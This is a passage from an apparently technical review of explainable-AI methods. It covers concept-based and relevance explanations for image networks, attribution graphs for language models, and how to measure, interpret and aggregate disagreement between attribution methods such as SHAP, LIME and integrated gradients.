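Guessing would give 50% in both columns, so integrated gradients were almost useless for this task. Yet the people who saw them were the most confident in their answers, at about 77%, compared with about 76% for the CRP group. Participants also rated integrated gradients and LRP as the clearest explanations and CRP as the least clear, so choosing an explanation by user preference would have led to the wrong choice here. The researchers suggest that CRP may have overwhelmed some people with information.

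CRP's advantage is large, but its false alarms would matter in practice. If 10 of 100 networks relied on a border, then at the rates in the table, users would correctly flag about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 25 of the other 90. Nearly three quarters of the warnings would be false.

Achtibat and colleagues caution that participants may have differed in technical training, and that they knew in advance which artefact to look for. People on the platform may also have been tired from hours of other work. Knowing the artefact in advance is probably the most important caveat, because Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that explanations were least reliable when users didn't know what shortcut to expect. The study also doesn't show which part of CRP helped, because no group saw an ordinary heat map with reference samples, or CRP maps with samples chosen by activation.

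### Explaining why one class beat another

A list of important concepts can be accurate without explaining why a network chose one class over a similar one. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, address this with a method that combines attribution, matrix factorisation and real examples. To explain a class, they collect up to 60 validation images that the network assigns to it, including misclassified ones because these may be needed to understand why the network fails.

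At a hidden layer, the researchers score each position using DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad, discard positions with negative scores, and multiply the remaining activations by their scores. They then use matrix factorisation to reduce the result to six concepts. Unlike the labrador groups, these concepts come from many images at once, and the attribution comes before the grouping. The researchers illustrate each concept with the small crops most similar to it from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

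To test an explanation, they join the best crop for each of the six concepts into one picture and check whether the network assigns it to the intended class. A stricter version uses only crops from images that the network assigned to other classes. The table shows the share of the 1,000 classes that passed.

| Network and layer | Crops from any image | Crops only from images assigned to other classes |
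|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, last convolutional layer | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet50, earlier layer | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples, last convolutional layer | 72.8% | 42.9% |

For example, the network labelled a combination of crops from a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball as "basketball", although it had labelled none of the original photographs that way. The stricter version also tests the concepts on better held-out data, because the concepts come only from images that the network assigned to the class and the test crops come from other images.

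Passing the test shows that the six crops are enough to produce the answer, but not that the network normally reaches it that way. A picture made of six unrelated crops is very unlike a photograph, and Herdt and Otero Baguer note that their method can also make adversarial examples. The last convolutional layer did best in the test, but they warn that its concepts may be harder for people to interpret.

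The method for contrasting classes deals with pairs such as the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky. Separate explanations of these dogs looked almost identical, and the network labelled the combined malamute crops "Eskimo dog". The researchers therefore trained a linear classifier to separate the hidden activations typical of each class. The classifier gives an activation vector x the score z = w · x + b. They kept only positions with a positive score, multiplied each activation by z and extracted six new concepts.

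The concepts that favoured "malamute" over "husky" now included grass, dogs' feet on grass and what looked like the tops of human heads. To test the last concept, the researchers pasted a person into the corner of 60 images that the network had labelled "husky". They also pasted a black shape into the images to check whether covering part of the picture was enough to change the label.

| Change to the image | Average probability of "husky" | Average probability of "malamute" |
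|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| Person added | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Black shape added | 0.342 | 0.189 |

The black shape lowered both probabilities slightly, while the person raised "malamute", so the explanation had helped reveal a real weakness in the network. However, the person came from an image that the network had labelled "malamute", and the cut-out may have contained other features of that class. Using several people from unrelated photographs would have made the test stronger.

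The researchers also took random pairs of classes and moved an image's activations in the direction the linear classifier had learned. With the best of ten step sizes for each pair, the prediction switched to the intended class in about 34% of pairs for the ordinary ResNet50 and about 80% for the adversarially trained one. The direction is therefore useful for some pairs, but in the ordinary network it often misses much of what separates two classes.

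The paper's medical example shows that real crops can hide details too. For a network that detects skin tumours in tissue images, the crops seemed to show whole islands of tumour cells. Images optimised through a generative network showed that some concepts responded to an island's edge, and only when that edge faced a particular direction.

### Searching a network by text

Looking through reference samples by hand becomes impractical for networks with thousands of units. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend and colleagues automate this step with CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. For each unit, they collect about 30 images that activate it strongly, crop out irrelevant areas with CRP, convert each crop into a list of numbers with CLIP, and average the lists. CLIP converts text into the same kind of list, so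 a user can type "watermark" and find the units whose images match it best. CRP then measures how relevant those units were to predictions on the test set.

The paper describes selecting the images from the test set, which keeps them separate from training. Elsewhere it calls the source a "(training) database". Training images are useful for finding the pictures from which the network learned a shortcut, but they provide weaker evidence about its behaviour on new images.

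Researchers used SemanticLens to check a ResNet50 classifier's reasons for the label "ox". They wrote one list of valid concepts, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and a second list of irrelevant concepts that often appear with oxen in the data, such as palm trees, carts and Indian people. Several units relevant to the "ox" label matched concepts on the second list.

They then used an image generator to make pictures with these features but no ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores for these pictures with its scores for real ox photographs. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated picture. It was above 0.98 when the pictures contained one irrelevant feature, and 0.91 when they contained all three. "Ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half of the pictures with all three. The irrelevant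 features therefore affected the network's predictions, but it still usually gave real ox photographs higher scores.

SemanticLens can also help find unknown shortcuts by listing units that are relevant to a prediction but match none of the user's concepts, so that a person can inspect them. The researchers first found the units for palm trees and watermarks this way. The approach depends on CLIP representing the feature well and on someone recognising it in the examples, so it could still miss a shortcut such as slight blur.

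A second test, on a network that detects melanoma, shows why finding the right units may not be enough to fix a fault. The researchers found units for red skin, plasters and rulers, none of which should affect the diagnosis. They removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer. In a separate attempt, they left out training images with these features, added artificial versions of the features at random to the remaining images, and retrained the network.

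Removing units and retraining the network each slightly improved accuracy on clean test images. But when the researchers added a red tint to images without melanoma, the accuracy of the network with units removed still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the tint. The network probably also represented redness in units that had not matched the label.

Dreyer and colleagues also asked more than 200 people to judge sets of example images. Automatic scores for how clear, how similar and how mixed the concepts looked correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. This supports using the scores to find units that people can interpret. It doesn't show that the labels are right, because a clear set of pictures can still misrepresent what a unit does on other images.

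### Attribution graphs for language models

Researchers have extended the combination to whole chains of features in language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's feed-forward blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the blocks' output instead of reproducing its own input. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

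For a particular prompt, the researchers freeze the attention weights and the scaling in the normalisation layers at the values they had in the original model. They also add error terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong, so the result exactly matches the original output. Between features, the calculation is now linear. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the total weight of all the direct paths between them. The contributions to a feature add up to its input before its activation threshold. If "Texas" contributes 6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", "capital" contributes 3 and an error term contributes 1, the feature's input is 10, and one tenth of it is unexplained.

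An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. To describe each feature, the researchers look at passages from public datasets that activate it, both strongly and weakly. They then group related features by hand and remove minor ones. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the features, and the share of behaviour explained falls by only 20%.

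In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also showed a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

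The researchers labelled and grouped the features before testing them in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features that promote capitals made it give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affected the answer. A list of the important words in the prompt could not have revealed that step.

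Changes in the model's answer are better evidence than changes in other features. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer during these tests, so some effects on earlier features automatically match the graph. In the methods paper, they usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which also makes success more likely.

Ameisen and colleagues give broader measurements for a smaller, 18-layer model. Without the error terms, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they tested only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. When they changed a feature, the effects in the two models were similar one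 layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

To check their labels for arithmetic features, the researchers could run the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. This exposed many mistakes in labels based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5. Few other subjects allow such a complete check, so similar mistakes in the labels of more abstract features would be harder to find.

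Freezing the attention weights also leaves a serious gap. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified the correct option, because that step depended on the attention weights. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from the successful ones.

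Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, and other researchers have since extended it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) applies it to multilingual models, keeping the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the connections that account for 95%. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) aims to reduce the manual work of grouping features.

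*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for models that take both images and text, but human experts still decide on the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds them for diffusion models that generate images. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one position and one step of the process, so explaining a whole image would take a great many graphs.

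## What should be done when attribution maps disagree?

When researchers run several attribution methods on the same prediction, the methods often assign conflicting scores to the same features. If two maps disagree, one may be wrong, or the methods may measure different things, in which case both maps may be right.

### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement. All but one said that the raw scores of different methods can't be compared directly. They look instead at which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these answers into six measures of disagreement.

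Suppose two methods explain why a model approved a loan:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Debt | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Age | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Savings | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Time in job | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the features are ranked by absolute value, income comes first for method A and debt for method B. The other three features have the same ranks in both. The next table shows the results of the six measures, the first four of which use only the top three features.

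| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both methods list | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position with the same sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 0.9 |
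| Rank correlation | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features | 0.9 |

Two attribution maps can agree completely by one measure and not at all by another, so an agreement score means little unless the study names the measure.

We also need to compare the figure with what chance would produce. Two random rankings of seven features share 71% of their top five on average, and always at least 60%. They also put half of all feature pairs in the same order on average, and their average rank correlation is zero.

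### How often do methods disagree?

Of the 25 data scientists, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreements between methods. All 25 regularly used explanation tools in their work at American technology and finance companies. Their answers show that disagreement is familiar to data scientists like these, but not what share of predictions it affects.

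Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement directly by applying six methods to test data: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP scores from a sample of feature combinations), the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad. The data were records of criminal defendants, loan applications, sentences from news articles, and photographs. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

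| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences | LIME with the other methods | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News sentences | KernelSHAP with the other methods | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Photographs, scored by region | LIME with KernelSHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, scored by pixel | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

The range is too wide for any single number to be typical. The two results for photographs don't show that LIME and KernelSHAP are better methods, because ranking a few large regions consistently is much easier than ranking thousands of pixels. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, even though there were only seven features to rank.

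On the two tabular datasets, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. We would expect this, because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second pair measures contributions.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When one of the explanations came from KernelSHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

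### Are the methods measuring the same thing?

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the disagreement between attribution maps is unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. They hold that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods make the same choices about what a missing feature means, which baseline to use, and how to move or sample between the baseline and the input.

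Even two versions of SHAP can fail this condition. Suppose a model returns f(x) = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, with an average of 0. For the input (2, 2), the prediction is 2 above average. One version of SHAP fills in an unknown feature with values from any other example, so x₂ never affects the output and the scores are (2, 0). Another version uses only examples that match the known features. Knowing that x₂ = 2 then implies that x₁ = 2, so the two features share the credit equally, with scores of (1, 1). The first result shows which feature the model uses, and the second shows what each feature reveals about the prediction.

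Sarpong and Commey propose a check with four steps:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature. A map of a class's raw score can differ from a map of its probability, and scores for pixels aren't comparable with scores for regions.
2. Compare the baselines and the treatment of missing features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses many more samples or steps.
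4. Report a real disagreement only if the methods match on the first two steps and approximation error can't explain the difference.

The check depends on papers reporting these details, so the same work gives a ten-item checklist. Its items include the exact output explained, the baseline, the random seeds, and whether anyone smoothed the map, clipped it or removed its signs before displaying it.

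Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the scores settled or used very large samples, which largely satisfies the third step. But comparing the gradient with KernelSHAP fails the second step, so much of the disagreement they measured would not count as real under this procedure. That disagreement still matters in practice because many users treat such maps as interchangeable.

The procedure is better at explaining disagreements than at settling them. If two methods use the same output, baseline, path and treatment of missing features, and both are computed exactly, they are nearly the same method, so little disagreement could remain by the fourth step except numerical noise.

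Other disagreements seem to reflect the model as well as the choice of method. For f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ and a baseline of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion all give the same scores. They differ only when the model responds nonlinearly to a feature or when features interact. How much they disagree is therefore a clue about the model, even though they compute different things.

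When the user's question is precise, running the model again on a changed input can often show which map is correct. In the small network used earlier to explain LRP, the basic and positive-weights rules gave x₂ opposite signs for the input (3, 1). Setting x₂ to zero raises the output, so the negative sign is correct for a user who wants to know whether x₂ raised or lowered the output compared with a value of zero.

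### Regions where the methods agree

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreement between attribution methods to two properties of the model and data: features that interact, and features that depend on each other. They then look for parts of the data where both are weak, so that different methods return nearly the same scores.

One of their examples is the model

f(x) = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

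where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Take an input with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so that the first term is 6. A method that fixes x₁ and averages over the other features gives x₁ a score of 0, because the term is 6 for half the examples and −6 for the other half. A method that keeps the other features and averages over x₁ gives it 6. SHAP splits the interaction equally and gives it 3. If we now compare the input only with examples in which x₂ = 1, the term is simply 3x₁ and all three methods give x₁ a score of 6.

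GRANITE finds such regions with a decision tree. At each step it tries many ways of splitting the data in two and keeps the split that most reduces the difference between two chosen explanations. The main test used hourly bicycle rental records, where one useful split separates working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained for a neural network after one, two and three levels of splitting. Three levels allow up to eight regions. The researchers found the regions on training data and measured the disagreement on test data.

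| Difference between the two explanations | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting interactions or not, in single predictions | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Counting interactions or not, in importance for accuracy | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| Allowing for correlated features or not, in average effects | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Allowing for correlated features or not, in importance for accuracy | 21% | 9% | 2% |

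These are large reductions, but splitting the data also changes what is being explained. Within the region x₂ = 1, x₂ never varies, so its score is zero and its contribution becomes part of the region's definition. Similarly, an explanation of Monday's rentals that compares them only with other working days can't show how much it mattered that Monday was a working day.

Some of the reduction may also come from making the regions smaller. If each region held only one example, there would be nothing to compare it with, so every score would be zero and all the methods would agree. Herbinger and colleagues prevent this with a minimum region size and a penalty for extra regions. Dividing the remaining disagreement by the size of the remaining scores would show how much of the reduction is real.

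The method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. Smooth changes can require so many regions that the result is hard to read. The experiments used tabular data, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent regions would be for photographs described only by their pixels.

### Accurate models can use different features

Attribution maps can also disagree when the same method is applied to two accurate models, because the models may have learned to use different features.

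In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 tabular datasets, then compared their SHAP scores on test examples that all five labelled the same way. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. For defendants whom a tree model and the linear model both labelled high-risk, the most important feature was prior convictions in the tree model and age in the linear model.

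A further comparison included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Tree model and neural network | 0.509 | 48.8% |

The paper explains the differences mainly by the type of model, but two neural networks disagreed nearly as often as two models of different types. Retraining a network could therefore noticeably change the ranking of features even if the predictions stay the same.

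The models were less alike than the paper's phrase "prediction-equivalent" suggests. In the main experiment, the five models' average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. Two models can also give the same label with probabilities of 51% and 99%. The study used different SHAP algorithms for the tree models and the linear one, which may explain some of the gap between them. When the study repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap between agreement among models of the same type and agreement across types was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP.

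Another experiment found perfect agreement between models trained with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on the same data with different random seeds. This result is weaker evidence than it looks. XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, which the paper used elsewhere. If it also used them here, the models were identical.

The right response to this kind of disagreement depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused them a loan needs an explanation of that model, so the features another model would have used are irrelevant. A scientist who wants to know which features matter in the world should be concerned if equally good models rank them differently.

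For the second purpose, Thackshanaramana averages the rank correlations between all pairs of models that give an example the same label. A fifth model agreed with four others 89.2% of the time when the four models' average was above 0.7, but only 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. The thresholds come from these datasets and may not suit others.

### What averaging can and cannot do

Many researchers deal with conflicting maps by averaging them, and there is a mathematical argument in favour. Suppose there is a correct map φ*, and k methods give the maps φ₁ to φ_k, with mean φ̄. Then

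‖φ̄ − φ*‖² = (1/k) Σ ‖φᵢ − φ*‖² − (1/k) Σ ‖φᵢ − φ̄‖²

The left side is the squared error of the mean map. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individual maps, and the second is how much the maps differ from their mean. The second term can't be negative, so the mean map's squared error is never larger than the average for the individual maps. This follows from the convexity of the squared error.

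The averaged map can easily be worse than the best single map. Suppose the correct score for a pixel is 2, and three methods give 1, 3 and 8. Their squared errors are 1, 1 and 36, which average about 12.7. The mean score is 4, and its squared error is also 4, well below 12.7 but four times the error of either of the first two methods. The guarantee that the mean's squared error won't exceed the methods' average squared error is also weak, because it would hold even if one of the maps were random numbers.

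How much averaging reduces random error depends on whether the methods make the same mistakes. If each map's error has variance s and the errors of any two maps have correlation r, the variance of the mean is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

(ks + k(k − 1)rs) / k² = s(r + (1 − r)/k)

Averaging five maps with independent errors reduces the error variance from s to 0.2s. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68s, so the five maps are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. Adding more maps hardly helps, because even a hundred would leave a variance of 0.604s.

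Attribution methods are likely to be highly correlated because they share much of their calculation. For example, gradient times input and LRP's basic rule produce the same map in a ReLU network, so including both in a combination counts that map twice.

Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the methods share. For example, several common methods give a black pixel a score of zero even if the network relied on its being black. Their average is also zero, and their agreement makes the mistake look more credible.

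All this assumes that the maps estimate the same thing. For the small network's input (3, 1), the basic, positive-weights and squared-weights rules gave (6, −1), (4, 1) and (2, 3). Their average, (4, 1), still adds up to the output of 5 and looks reasonable. But it gives x₂ a positive score, which is the wrong sign for a user who wants to know whether x₂ helped, while the basic rule alone gave the correct negative sign.

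Scores from methods that use different units also need rescaling first, which can distort them. A common approach is to rescale each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This would turn signed scores of −4, 0 and 1 into 0, 0.8 and 1. The feature with the strongest effect would then score 0, and the feature with no effect would look almost as important as the top one.

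### Aggregation schemes compared

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) averaged rescaled SHAP and LIME scores for a model that predicts loan defaults from 17 inputs. The two methods shared 80% of their top ten features, compared with the 59% expected from random rankings. But their agreement on the order of those features could be due to chance (Kendall's rank correlation = 0.43, p = 0.18).

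The system then passed the averaged scores to a small language model, which wrote an explanation for the loan officer. In one case the researchers checked, the explanation described three factors as raising the risk when the scores showed them lowering it. Pratama and Tseng partly blame unstable scores, noting that the score for income was positive for about half the applicants and negative for the rest. That seems a poor example of instability, because SHAP compares each applicant's prediction with the average prediction, so income should lower the predicted risk for some applicants and raise it for others. The weak agreement on order is a better reason to distrust the averaged scores, and neither those scores nor the explanation showed it to the loan officer.

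Other researchers have tried to improve on a plain average. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explainability methods for neural networks stabilizes explanations*, and Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and aggregating feature-based model explanations*, combined the scores of several methods into new ones. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, credit this work with improving measures such as stability and pairwise rank agreement. The variance formula predicts greater stability, but greater stability does not correct errors that the methods share.

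Decker and colleagues (2024) use a weighted average, with weights chosen to make the result more robust or more faithful. Weights can help when some methods are much noisier than others. Suppose two maps have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4. A plain average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first map alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the variance to 0.8, which is lower than that of either map. But nobody knows the true error variances of real maps, so anyone combining them has to choose the weights using a substitute, such as a deletion test, and that test's faults carry over to the combined map.

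*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) combines SHAP, LIME and Anchor, a method that finds a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. For each prediction, the paper scores every method on complexity, stability and faithfulness. A method gets a high weight if its scores are close to the best achieved by any method and far from the worst. Each feature's final score is the weighted sum of 1/rank² over the three methods.

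They tested this on random forests for five tabular datasets, ranking the combined explanation and its three components from 1 (best) to 4. The table shows the published results averaged over the datasets.

| Explanation | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 1.58 | 2.66 | 2.34 |
| SHAP | 3.24 | 1.02 | 2.16 |
| LIME | 3.52 | 2.42 | 2.80 |
| Anchor | 1.66 | 3.82 | 2.70 |

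SHAP alone was far more stable than the combination and slightly more faithful. The combination's only clear advantage over SHAP was in complexity. Complexity is calculated from the ranks alone, and all rankings of the same features without ties use the same set of ranks, so they all get the same score. The combination's advantage must therefore come from how it handles ties.

The test was also small, with only five or ten predictions per dataset. It favoured the combination, because Chatterjee and colleagues used the same three measures to choose the weights and to judge the result. They said they aimed only to keep the combination from coming last on any measure. A user who cares mainly about stability or faithfulness would have done better with SHAP.

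### Averaging over models

The averaging scheme with the clearest benefit applies one attribution method to many models. Caraker and colleagues developed it for boosted trees with correlated features. When two features carry nearly the same information, the first tree picks one almost arbitrarily. Later trees are fitted to the remaining errors, which makes them slightly more likely to pick the same feature, so its advantage grows. Another training run might produce a model that favours the other feature and predicts equally well.

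The DASH method trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP scores. To measure stability, the researchers repeated the whole process 50 times and calculated the average rank correlation between the resulting importance rankings.

| Data | Best single model | Average over models that differ only in random seed | DASH |
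|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear, feature correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The breast cancer data contain many measurements of nearly the same thing, such as a tumour's radius, perimeter and area, and the ranking from a single model was close to useless there. Just retraining with different seeds gave most of the improvement. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models without selecting for variety reached 0.976, so DASH's selection step isn't always worthwhile. On the synthetic data, a single very large model with about 15,000 trees had a stability of 0.938, lower than that of the ordinary single model.

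These results also illustrate that averaging can cancel arbitrary differences between the models in a run, but not the errors they share because they learn from the same data. In an experiment that varied the model and the data separately, averaging reduced the variation due to model choice from 0.636 to 0.089, but the variation due to the data only from 0.588 to 0.405.

Here the averaged maps all come from the same method with the same settings, so they are much more comparable than a mixture of SHAP and LIME maps. But the average explains a group of models instead of one. It suits a scientist asking which measurements carry information about a tumour. It would be misleading as an explanation of one model's diagnosis, because that model may rely on the radius alone, while the average divides the credit among radius, perimeter and area.

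Caraker and colleagues also report how much each feature's scores vary between models, relative to the feature's importance. This is useful alongside any averaged map because an average can hide disagreement. A feature that scores 2 in every model has the same average as one that scores 4 in half the models and 0 in the other half.

### Training a network so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues change the network instead of the maps. During training, they minimise a combination of two quantities:

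(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

Disagreement is low when the gradient and integrated gradients are highly correlated in both their scores and their ranks. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily agreement counts.

They trained small networks on three tabular datasets. On unseen California housing data, with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On a dataset about electricity prices, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Larger values of λ generally reduced accuracy more, though the networks stayed more accurate than a linear model.

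The methods could agree without being informative, since agreement would be perfect if they all gave the same meaningless ranking. To test for this, the researchers added random features to the data and counted how often at least one ranked among the five most important. Compared with ordinary training, the new training reduced this from 11.8% to 9.1% of cases for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1% to less than 1% for SmoothGrad on data from a bank's marketing campaign.

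So the explanations remained informative, but the test only shows that the methods can distinguish real features from random ones. The methods could all rank the real features in the same wrong order and still pass.

Agreement could also rise for the good reason that the network has become simpler. The researchers found that their training made the networks more nearly linear, and many attribution methods give the same attributions for linear models. But when they made networks more linear by penalising large weights instead, agreement hardly improved. This may be because some methods differ even for a linear model. For f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 4), the gradient ranks x₁ first, while gradient times input gives scores of 2 and 4 and ranks x₂ first.

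Training for agreement also makes agreement less useful as evidence. Agreement between two methods on an ordinary network gives some reason to trust both, though less if they share most of their calculation, but on a network trained to make them agree, it mainly shows that the training worked. Tests that don't involve attribution maps, such as changing a feature and running the network again, are still as useful. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test whether people make better judgements about networks trained this way.
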